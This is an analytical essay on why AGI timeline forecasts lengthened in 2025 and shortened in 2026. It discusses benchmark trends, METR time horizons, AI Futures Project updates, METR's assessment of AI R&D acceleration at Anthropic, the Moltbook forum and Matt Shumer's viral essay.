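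Other comparisons between generations misled people because the older tests had become too easy. Lovely asked the *New Scientist* article's author which benchmarks he had in mind, and one he named was MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 44% on it, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few more points. GPT-4 had left only 14 points to gain, so no later model could match its 42-point improvement over GPT-3.

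Frequent launches make this disappointment likely even when progress is fast. GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year, as The Decoder reports, but the typical leader since then has lasted about seven weeks. If scores rise 14 points a year, a new leader after seven weeks would be only about two points better than the last. The forecaster in the example of lumpy launches overestimated progress on launch day, but with small, frequent launches she may underestimate it, because she compares each model with the previous one without adding up the gains.

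One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz thought OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o3, which would probably have changed the headlines but not the test results. The name was still some evidence about progress, because a company that reserves a name for its next great advance and then gives it to a modest one two years later may have nothing much better to offer. Altman said OpenAI could have built another giant model but lacked the computing power to serve it to everyone, so it made a cheaper one. Both explanations could be true, but only the first is a reason for longer timelines.

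### An update that began with doubling times

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated when AI research and development would be fully automated, which is a different milestone from AGI. Since the start of the year, he had lowered his probability of this happening by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

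Greenblatt had grown more doubtful about the next few years, but hardly at all about the years after them. He moved 10 percentage points out of the period before 2029, five to the next four years and five to 2033 or later. His January figures implied that if automation had not come before 2029, it had a 25 ÷ 75 = 33% chance of coming in the following four years. His August figures implied a 30 ÷ 85 = 35% chance. Someone who had simply become disillusioned with AI would probably have lowered this chance as well as the chance of automation before 2029.

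He lengthened his forecast even though progress had sped up. He estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But he had thought it plausible that they would grow much faster still and reach eight hours by August. Since that leap would have moved his forecast earlier, conservation of expected evidence required its absence to move it later. Suppose he had given the leap a 50% chance if automation was coming before 2029 and a 5% chance if it was not. Its absence would then be 1.9 times as likely in the second case (95% against 50%), which would lower his probability of automation before 2029 from 25% to 15%.

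He also extrapolated from the measurements. GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 25 minutes with 80% reliability. A working month of 167 hours is 400 times as long, or between eight and nine doublings away. He expected each doubling to take 170 days, so models would need four more years to reach it. He then allowed substantially more than a year to get from there to AI that can do all research engineering, and perhaps another three to eighteen months to automate the rest of AI research. Nearly every stage would have to go faster than he expected for AI research to be automated by 2029.

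A reader asked whether Greenblatt was putting too much weight on one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap instead of impressive. Most of Greenblatt's argument would have held without GPT-5, because in August no publicly tested model from any company was anywhere near an eight-hour time horizon, though the objection would be a good one against someone who had reacted to GPT-5 alone. Later releases gave the reader's theory little support. The more expensive GPT-5 Pro scored only 150.3 on the Epoch index in October, and in November METR gave OpenAI's next coding model a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes.

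Forecasters on LessWrong used the same measurements to test *AI 2027*. In a discussion begun by tdko, a commenter noted that the scenario's steepest curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Reaching that from GPT-5's 25 minutes would have required the horizon to double every 45 days. The commenter's argument against the curve did not depend on whether people liked using GPT-5.

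Greenblatt's arithmetic was sound, but AI progress has been faster than he expected. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. He had given only a 25% chance that a 96-day doubling time would last until 2028. In May 2026, METR updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with a model that reached the limits of its tests, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the horizon had doubled every 170 days, it would have been only about 7 hours by then, or 11 hours from the revised starting point. His forecast for 2029 could still be right, because much of it depends on the later stages, which time horizons do not measure.

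### Why the Metaculus median moved

Metaculus forecasts also moved later. On the strict AGI question, the one with the model car and the two-hour Turing test, the median moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later, according to 80,000 Hours.

The forecast date moved back 28 months in about 13 months. The ordinary drift that comes with waiting accounts for 13 of those 28 months, so only about 15 need further explanation. These two readings are not enough to tell how much of the change came after GPT-5, or how much came from new people joining the question.

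80,000 Hours attributes the longer timelines mainly to what people learned about reasoning models during the year. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Enthusiasts had hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, but models that had become much better at mathematics still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. One senior employee of an AI company said this had lengthened his timeline because it ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

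The gains also looked hard to repeat. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models longer to think. Developers could raise thinking time from almost nothing to a minute per question, but the world did not have enough chips to raise it from one minute to a hundred for ordinary use. Reinforcement learning also took a lot of compute, since a model may write hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that it might be a millionth as efficient as pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

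These are good reasons for a longer forecast, and people could have learned most of them without using GPT-5. Other reasons on the list are weaker. 80,000 Hours mentions several long-standing worries that became more salient in late 2025, such as the inability of AI systems to keep learning on the job as a new employee does. Someone who changes a forecast only because people are discussing an old worry more is relying on the availability heuristic. Another year without visible progress on the problem is some evidence for a longer forecast, but less than the increased attention might suggest.

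80,000 Hours doubted its own explanation. AI companies have repeatedly run out of gains from one way of improving their models and then found another, so diminishing returns from the current method may be a poor guide to the overall pace. The costs were also falling quickly. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass a difficult reasoning test, and a year later it matched that result for $11 per question. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours added that Ord's estimate was based on limited data from early models and might be too pessimistic.

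Its account also includes a study that counts against the shift. The study checked predictions that people with fairly short timelines had made at the start of 2025, and found that their forecasts of AI test scores were about right on average. If models scored roughly as well as these people had expected, they would have needed some other reason to lengthen their timelines, such as learning how poorly the gains carried over to everyday work. Greenblatt's case was different because he had thought much higher scores were plausible.

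### Whether progress had slowed

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, argued on technical grounds that the slowdown was real. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because OpenAI pretrained larger models on more text. Once that stopped yielding large gains, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular tasks. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it. He expected post-training to bring better products, but not the large leaps that the companies' predictions required.

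Mowshowitz and Lovely thought people were mistaking a bad launch for a stall in AI progress. Mowshowitz compared the reaction to the one in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and many people wrongly concluded that China had caught up with the United States. R1 had a good app, a fresh style and lucky timing, while GPT-5 had a broken router, an unpopular style and a launch soon after other strong models. People had also tried the fast version of GPT-5 and overlooked the much more capable thinking version. Neither writer defended the launch, and Lovely blamed much of the reaction on Altman's exaggerated claims.

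Mowshowitz and Lovely have clearly been closer to right about measured ability. The best score on the Epoch index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 155.1 in December 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Newport had asked whether AI might stay about as good as it was "for a while", but it was measurably better within months.

Newport was partly right about the mechanism. Greenblatt also thought that pretraining was bringing smaller gains than before, and Epoch AI finds that reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast as others. But Newport wrongly assumed that post-training could only tune abilities a model already had. Several researchers told 80,000 Hours that older models almost never completed software tasks that take people more than about ten minutes, however long the models had to think, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning can often do tasks that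 take hours.

His doubts about usefulness were harder to dismiss. He quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had heard few companies say that the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024. METR, which did not doubt that the models were improving, observed in November that AI agents did worse in messy real settings than on its tests. They could solve hour-long programming problems but still make "catastrophic errors" when stocking a vending machine. But the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose almost fivefold in 2025, to an annual rate of about $30 billion, while the forecasters in the study had expected $16 billion. Customers were evidently finding uses for the models, and as coding agents spread over the winter, many users who had shared Marcus's impression changed their minds.

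## Coding agents and the shortening of forecasts in early 2026

On 24 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a new model for its coding agent, Claude Code. Opinion shifted only over the following weeks, when programmers and people who had never programmed tried the agent during the winter holidays. By April 2026, several forecasters who had lengthened their timelines in 2025 had shortened them again. This episode closely resembles the engineer's Tuesday, because many people used a coding agent themselves before opinion shifted. One forecaster wrote down which part of his change came from being impressed.

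### A leap that came weeks after the launch

Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, had used coding agents for six to nine months when he published *Claude Code Hits Different* on Interconnects. He compared using the latest version of Claude Code to trying ChatGPT for the first time, because he could now describe a piece of software and watch it appear. He also noticed that the agent seemed to improve weeks after it began running on the new model, and guessed that a small change to the product had brought a large gain, "real (or perceived)". Users might also have learned to give the agent bigger tasks, or read so many enthusiastic posts that they expected more of it.

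The software author Martin Fowler had a simpler explanation for part of the delay. In *November Inflection* (2026), he wrote that the Christmas break gave people who had been too busy at work a couple of weeks to try the new models. The number of first encounters in a month therefore depended on people's free time as well as on what AI could do. If many people have their first striking experience in the same fortnight, AI will seem to have leapt forward, even if the models have improved steadily since the summer.

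Fowler quoted Adam Tornhill, who had programmed for almost four decades and wrote his last lines of code by hand sometime in late 2025, without noticing at the time. He continued to produce software, but AI agents wrote it under his direction. A lasting change in working habits is better evidence of usefulness than an afternoon's excitement, but it is weak evidence of how soon the next model will arrive.

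The most quotable story came from a Google engineer responsible for the company's Gemini programming interface. By her account, which 80,000 Hours retold, her team had tried different designs for a system over a year, and Claude Code then rebuilt a prototype of it within an hour. Comparing those times gives a speedup of several thousandfold, which is an overstatement because the team had spent that year finding out what to build, and she presumably knew the answer when she wrote her request. A prototype also leaves out much of the work of a finished system.

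More launches followed while excitement was still high. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in early February, and both companies claimed that the new models had been instrumental in their own development. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6, which matched or beat the larger models on important practical tests at a quarter of the cost.

### Two programmers and the same model

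Not everyone who tried Claude Code with Opus 4.5 was impressed. One programmer used it to build a note-taking app and found almost no improvement since August. The programmer first worked out a detailed specification, a design and a step-by-step plan with the agent, and told it to write tests before code. When that failed, the programmer gave it a short description and let it take the lead, which also failed.

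Another programmer, who maintained about a million lines of code, replied that Opus 4.5 was a vast improvement. With little guidance, it had converted about 2,000 lines of tests from an old framework to a new one, making fewer mistakes than the previous model had. Despite their disagreement, both programmers thought the agent needed close supervision and expected it to do well at converting existing code from one form to another.

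Lambert had found agents much easier to use on new projects than on large existing ones, but here the new project failed and the existing one succeeded. This may be because the existing project's results were easier to check. Converted tests either work or don't, but there is no such clear standard for whether an app suits its owner's taste.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that current models' time horizon on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, it estimates the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. A model with a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of 200 hours on easily checked work and three to five hours on work inside an AI company. Two competent people who used the same model for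 a week, one on each kind of work, could honestly report abilities at least 40 times apart.

Forecasters probably heard more from people who were impressed by coding agents than from people who were disappointed. The programmer with the note-taking app suspected that people with poor results blamed their own lack of skill and kept quiet. Lambert expected enthusiasts to encourage this by telling doubtful friends that they had a "skill issue". The programmer also described repeatedly being convinced by other people's stories that there had been a great leap, then returning to serious coding and expecting advanced AI later than ever.

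### Individual forecasts that moved together

In April 2026, one forecaster charted how individuals' predicted dates for AGI had moved over the previous few years. The chart covered people who had published at least two dated forecasts, had given some idea of their uncertainty, and used AGI to mean roughly AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Tracking individuals avoids the composition effect that makes the Metaculus medians of 2022 hard to interpret.

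In 2023 and 2024, most people on the chart moved their dates earlier. In 2025, everyone who updated moved later except Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Those who moved later included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*; the forecaster Peter Wildeford; and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated moved earlier, including the person who made the chart.

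The chart is less precise than this pattern suggests. Its maker applied definitions loosely, and some forecasters had changed their definitions between forecasts. The chart also rounds each forecast to one of four dates, with August 2025 counted as late 2025, so it cannot show whether people changed their forecasts before or after they tried a particular model.

The unanimity of early 2026 was only among forecasters who updated, and it leaves out those who saw no reason to change. A forecaster who has just moved from 2032 to 2029 is more likely to write about it than one who still expects advanced AI in 2032. Most of those who updated also followed the same measurements and read one another's forecasts, so ten of them moving together may be little more evidence than one.

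The reversal from later to earlier dates was at most partly a recency effect. *AI 2027* originally did not account for AI improvements getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. According to 80,000 Hours, adding this factor moved its dates one to two years later. That part of the lengthening in 2025 came from correcting a model, so a later change of mood would be no reason to undo it.

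The forecaster who made the chart knew that people should not be able to predict the direction of their own next update, a principle called conservation of expected evidence. This forecaster therefore took the others' changes as a reason to update at once. The principle supports doing so if the others knew something new. If they had mostly been impressed by one another's enthusiasm, the update would have added to an information cascade.

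### How much came from being impressed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* in April 2026. In it, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave unusually detailed reasons for changing their forecasts of when an "automated coder" would arrive. This milestone is narrower than AGI, and is reached once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

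| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Median around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Median in April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon, before | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Doubling time, after | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| Time horizon needed, at 80% reliability | Cut from 3 years to 1 | No cut listed |

Most of the reasons they listed are measurements. They switched to METR's revised time horizons, added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 to the data, and concluded that horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

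Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At four months per doubling, removing those doublings brings the date forward by about six months, a third of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift.

This simplifies their model, in which later doublings can take less time than earlier ones, and probably overstates how much time the cut saves. In August 2025, GPT-5 could do tasks of about 25 minutes with 80% reliability. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take another 12.2 doublings. At a constant four months each, that would take until September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. He presumably expects the doublings to speed up, which would make the ones he removed the shortest, since they come last. If each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, models reach a working year around June 2028, and the cut saves only about two and a half months, a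 seventh of the shift.

The change in the doubling time could account for most of the rest. If the remaining wait shrinks in proportion, Kokotajlo's 48 months at the end of 2025 become 48 × 4 ÷ 5.5 = 35, which moves his date about 13 months earlier. Lifland's date would move by about as much. Lifland's actual median moved by more than a year and a half without any listed cut in the required horizon, so measurements could produce a shift of this size.

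Nobody has measured how long a task an AI system must be able to do before a company could replace its engineers, and the AI Futures Project later acknowledged that any finite length might be too short. Forecasters therefore have to judge this requirement, and it was reasonable for Kokotajlo to draw on his impression of a strong model. But doing so risks counting the model twice, because Opus 4.6 had already raised the measured trend. It justified a lower requirement only if it was more useful than its measured horizon would suggest.

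There was some reason to think so. The Redwood essay's author had expected time horizons on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. The extra factor of five is 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress at Kokotajlo's rate. But models look best on these tasks, and an automated coder would also have to do the tasks on which their horizons are shorter.

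### Steady progress and a usefulness threshold

In February, 80,000 Hours added a note to its account of 2025 saying that the renewed urgency was "probably overshooting", just as the calm of the previous October had probably overshot in the other direction. It thought the excitement had some basis, but expected the mood to change more than the technology had.

It also offered an explanation that requires no acceleration. AI systems might have become just good enough to be worth using in ordinary workplaces, and people then adopted them in a rush. Simon Willison, a programmer whom Fowler quotes, described models that improve gradually until they cross "an invisible capability line" and can suddenly solve many harder coding problems.

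Suppose a task takes the engineer 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, she spends 15 minutes writing instructions and checking the result. If the agent fails, she spends another 30 minutes sorting out its work and then does the task herself. Her expected time with the agent is therefore 15 minutes plus 90 minutes times the chance of failure. At a success rate of 45%, that is 64.5 minutes, so she has no reason to use the agent. At 55%, it is 55.5 minutes, so she should use it for every such task. If the success rate rises by two percentage points a month, she goes from never using the agent to always using it within five months, even though it improves at a constant rate.

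Someone who knew how reliable coding agents had to be to become useful, and expected steady progress to get them there about when it did, should not shorten her timeline when they do. Few people knew this, though. Someone who thought agents needed an 80% success rate to be useful, and finds them useful at 55%, has learned that AI can affect work sooner than she expected, but not that its abilities are growing faster.

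More useful coding agents could still speed up AI progress, because AI companies employ programmers. The Redwood essay predicted faster progress that year partly for this reason, since AI had turned out to be useful at a lower level of ability. The threshold explanation is therefore compatible with short timelines. It implies that the winter's leap in usefulness was poor evidence that progress had already accelerated, but it leaves open whether acceleration would follow.

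### What the measurements showed by the summer

If excitement alone had shortened forecasts, they should have lengthened again after the winter while the measurements stayed on their old trend. Public measurements did stay close to that trend. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising by roughly 15 points a year, with no noticeable jump over Christmas.

Even steady progress was more than many people had expected. Analysts had lengthened their timelines in 2025 because they expected the gains from letting models think longer to run out. Each month that progress continued at the old pace was evidence against that expectation and a reason to partly reverse the change.

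METR's time horizons matched the fast trend that Kokotajlo and Lifland had relied on. Doubling every four months from GPT-5's revised time horizon of 3.6 hours would have given about 17 hours by early May 2026. That is just beyond the range of METR's tasks, so METR could no longer tell from its measurements whether the trend had sped up.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August that their timelines had become slightly shorter since April. They had largely replaced the method that depended on a required time horizon, and now preferred one based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and estimated that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19,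 which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This gives May 2028, very close to his April median.

Two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for greater confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person had chosen the uncertain numbers in all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views, though they had mostly chosen the numbers before looking at the results.

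The new method also made the forecast depend partly on users' impressions again. The uplift estimate drew in part on a survey of Anthropic employees, whose average answer in April 2026 was that AI made them four times as fast. METR's developer trial had shown that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. Kokotajlo allowed for this by using an uplift of 2 instead of 4, and regarded 1.04 as a rough lower bound. Starting from 1.04, his calculation gives an automated coder in April 2030, almost two years later than with 2.

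*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) relied less on anyone's feelings. It compared the *AI 2027* scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened, and found in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this estimate to about 75%. If that rate continued, the automated coder that the scenario places at the start of 2027 would arrive in the middle of that year. This method is also open to criticism, because the result depends on which predictions they include and how they average them. But they had published the predictions before they tried any of the models that later impressed them.

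On Metaculus, the median forecast for the strict AGI question moved from November 2033 around January 2026 to October 2032 in late July, according to the site's list of questions. If forecasters had learned nothing in those six months, the median would have moved about six months later. It moved 13 months earlier, so the change in opinion shifted it by about 19 months.

Over the nineteen months to July 2026, the two swings almost cancelled out. The Metaculus community's median was July 2031 at the start of 2025. If forecasters had ignored all news and moved it one month later for each month that passed, it would have reached February 2033, four months later than the actual median in July 2026. This is what one would expect if forecasters had overreacted in both directions, but it could also happen if the news really was disappointing in 2025 and equally encouraging in 2026.

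### A larger shift in November

The forecasts moved much more that autumn than they had in the spring. On 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

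METR's estimate seems to contradict Epoch's steady public index because the two measure different things. Epoch's index follows the best released model from any company, while METR's estimate covers only Anthropic and includes models it had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Zvi Mowshowitz granted that, judging by released models alone, one could reasonably argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. He thought the unreleased models ruled out that argument. The news site Bot Mutiny reported in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

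METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, though with great uncertainty. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out what this would mean for Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, so doubling its overall pace might require researchers to improve their methods two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimated a speedup of about ten times.

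Anthropic employees had estimated their own speedup at about 12 times. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because they were quick responses to informal polls, but they match a figure that Cotra derived from measured progress. Unlike the developers in METR's 2025 trial, who were wrong about the direction of the effect, the Anthropic employees may have been roughly right about its size. The match could also be luck, because each step of Cotra's calculation has a wide range.

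Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded within days with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), in which they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would prefer, working alone, to the best human researchers working without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

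They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November, so either the model or the measurement was wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed the model. They had some grounds for this, because several simple extrapolations also pointed to 2027 or 2028, but those extrapolations relied heavily on data from the same company.

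The measurement is less certain than their forecast suggests. A true acceleration factor of only 1.3 would not have surprised METR. If AI caused 80% of that, it contributed a factor of about 1.24, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, by Mowshowitz's account. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier growth it compared with the past year may have been unusually slow. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside forecasters had to rely on METR's judgement of it.

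The document behind this shift was technical and heavily redacted, so vividness can hardly explain the shift, but the document's prominence might. Mowshowitz pointed out that the documentation for Opus 5.5 had reported a speedup of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worried that some people were overreacting, but thought that many were correcting an earlier failure to update. If he is right, forecasters were too slow to take in evidence the company had already published, then updated all at once when an independent group produced a widely discussed number.

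METR's comparison period begins in October 2025, so the holiday users who thought in December that AI was speeding up may have been right. But METR's result does not show that they had reasoned well. METR based its estimate on a year of test scores, including those of models that Anthropic trained between July and October 2026, and Cotra thinks the initial speedup had mixed causes. An evening with Claude Code could not have revealed any of this. The April forecasts deserve more credit for foresight because they had moved mainly in response to measured doubling times, though judged by what was known in November, they had moved too little.

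## Viral stories and headline scores in 2026

A forecaster can try AI on only a few tasks herself, so much of what she believes about it comes from stories and scores that other people chose to share. Their choices can mislead her even when every story is true.

Suppose a million people each give a new AI system one task, and 0.1% of them get a striking success, so there are 1,000 successes to post. A reader who sees twenty of these learns almost nothing about the success rate. If the rate had been 5%, there would have been 50,000 successes but no more room in her feed, so she would probably have seen twenty anyway. Those twenty will still come easily to mind, which makes success seem common.

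Viral failures mislead in the same way. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time still fails 1,000 times in a million attempts, which is enough to convince another reader that it is useless. The number of stories also grows with the number of users. If ten million people try the system instead of one million, they will have ten times as many successes and failures to post. Launches attract new users, so some of the stories after a launch would appear even if the model were no better than the last one.

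A shared success still carries some information. If it is genuine, the system has done the task at least once, which matters to anyone who thought the task impossible. The best of 50,000 successes will also tend to be more impressive than the best of 1,000. But readers need to know that an AI system really did what the story describes, and they could not know this for one of the biggest AI stories of early 2026.

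### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum, opened on 28 January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while people watched. Within days, screenshots showed agents debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humanity obsolete and apparently inventing a private language. Elon Musk thought the site marked the start of the singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, formerly Tesla's head of AI, called it "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent".

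Outsiders soon found that people could have written any of the posts on Moltbook. Researchers at the security company Wiz discovered that the site had left its database open, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran its 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could use the open database to post as any agent. According to NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?*, a critic named Nagli said his agent had registered hundreds of thousands of accounts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

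One of the best-known posts was a manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans". Euronews (2026) reported that Peter Girnus, an American product manager, said he had written it while posing as Agent #847,291. He joked that the year's best evidence of AGI had come from "a guy with a golden retriever". His confession was also a popular social media post, and his word is the only support for it.

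In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of the activity came from people. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a person can prompt one at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours give a score of 0, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human influence. Li also looked for the first post on each of six viral themes, including the religion and the manifestos, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent.

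These percentages are rough, because an agent on an unreliable computer would also post irregularly. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which would be consistent with attentive owners returning first. But Li also found unusually many regular posters over the first few days and said these agents had not needed reconnecting, which contradicts the first explanation. The open database and the posts that Stewart traced are better evidence of human involvement than the timing.

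The amount of human involvement also varied. *When Agents Talk (2026)* describes how owners wrote files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, some leaving it more freedom than others. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users said they shaped the material and direction of their agents' posts more than they controlled each one. An agent that announced a new religion might have acted on its own initiative, at its owner's request, or because its owner had given it a taste for the absurd.

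The posts people shared made the site look stranger than it was. Before the shutdown, anti-human content made up 0.43% of posts by Li's count, and Crustafarianism 0.51%. At that rate, a day with 43,000 posts would include about 185 anti-human ones, enough for many alarming screenshots. Readers who saw only those screenshots could easily have concluded that most posts were like them.

Even if agents had written every post unprompted, Moltbook would have been weak evidence about AGI. Chatbots could write manifestos and invent religions on request years earlier. Having tens of thousands of agents read and answer one another was new, but their exchanges were shallow. About 94% of comments were replies to a post rather than to another comment, and agents that received a comment returned the interaction only about 1% of the time.

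The discovery that people wrote some of the posts is not evidence that AI is progressing slowly. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), Stewart described the site as a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics people chose. But he stressed that autonomous agents already exist and are improving quickly.

No forecaster is known to have changed a timeline because of Moltbook. The timing would fit, since the individual forecasts FutureSearch charted shifted to earlier dates in the same months, but the AI Futures Project listed METR's measurements first among the reasons for its own shift. Musk and Karpathy expressed amazement but gave no date or probability, so it is unclear whether either came to expect AGI sooner.

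### An essay with 80 million views

Two weeks after Moltbook opened, Matt Shumer's *Something big is happening in AI* also went viral (Shumer, 2026). Shumer runs OthersideAI, a company that makes an AI writing assistant. Unlike with Moltbook, the problem was that the story came from only one user, though readers didn't have to doubt that he had used the AI systems he described. He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus overseas and most thought them odd. He believed the public was again dismissing a warning as overblown.

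He had first published the roughly 5,000-word essay on X. It had more than 20 million views within a day and 65 million after two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a critical reply. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* puts the eventual total at more than 80 million, though a view doesn't mean someone read to the end.

Shumer's main evidence was his own work with that winter's coding agents. He would tell an agent what to build, walk away, and return to find the work finished. He wrote that one of the latest models had something that felt "like judgment. Like taste."

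Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected that this evidence was "almost entirely personal". He also rejected the comparison with the pandemic, because a virus spreads regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches workplaces through markets, regulation, purchasing decisions and liability rules, all of which take time. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, accepted that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed, but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

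These objections mostly don't dispute Shumer's account of the agents. They question the inferences from software to other kinds of work, and from what AI can do to what employers will do with it. Someone forecasting AGI, defined by ability, can set aside Pavón's point about slow institutions, which matters much more for forecasting job losses. But they still need a reason to think that an agent that can build an app will soon be able to do most other cognitive work.

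The comparison with February 2020 has another weakness, because Shumer chose a warning that came true. After a disaster, anyone can find an ignored warning that proved right. To know how seriously to take the next one, a reader would also have to count the warnings that came to nothing, which few people remember. By early March 2020, anyone could also extrapolate from case counts. The nearest equivalent for AI is a series of measurements such as METR's time horizons, which support a forecast better than one person's experience does.

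The essay's eighty million views do not make it evidence of more than one user's experience. A reader who sees it on X, then in *Fortune*, then in a colleague's email may feel that three sources agree, though all three repeat the same man's account. The essay also did not spread so far by chance. Many people tried the same agents that winter, including the programmer whose note-taking app went badly, but hardly any of their reports reached such a large audience.

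The essay could still have justified a change of mind, as ChatGPT did for Barnett, in a reader who had not known what AI could already do. Shumer told CNBC that his core message was that workers should start experimenting with AI, which is sensible advice whether AGI is three or thirty years away.

No published forecast is known to have changed because of Shumer's essay. It may have affected the public more, but the number of views doesn't measure how many readers changed their minds or by how much. That would require forecasts from the same readers before and after they read it.

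### Two scores for one model

A benchmark score avoids some of these problems, because the testers choose the tasks in advance and count the failures. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to discover by experimenting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people without prior knowledge had solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37%.

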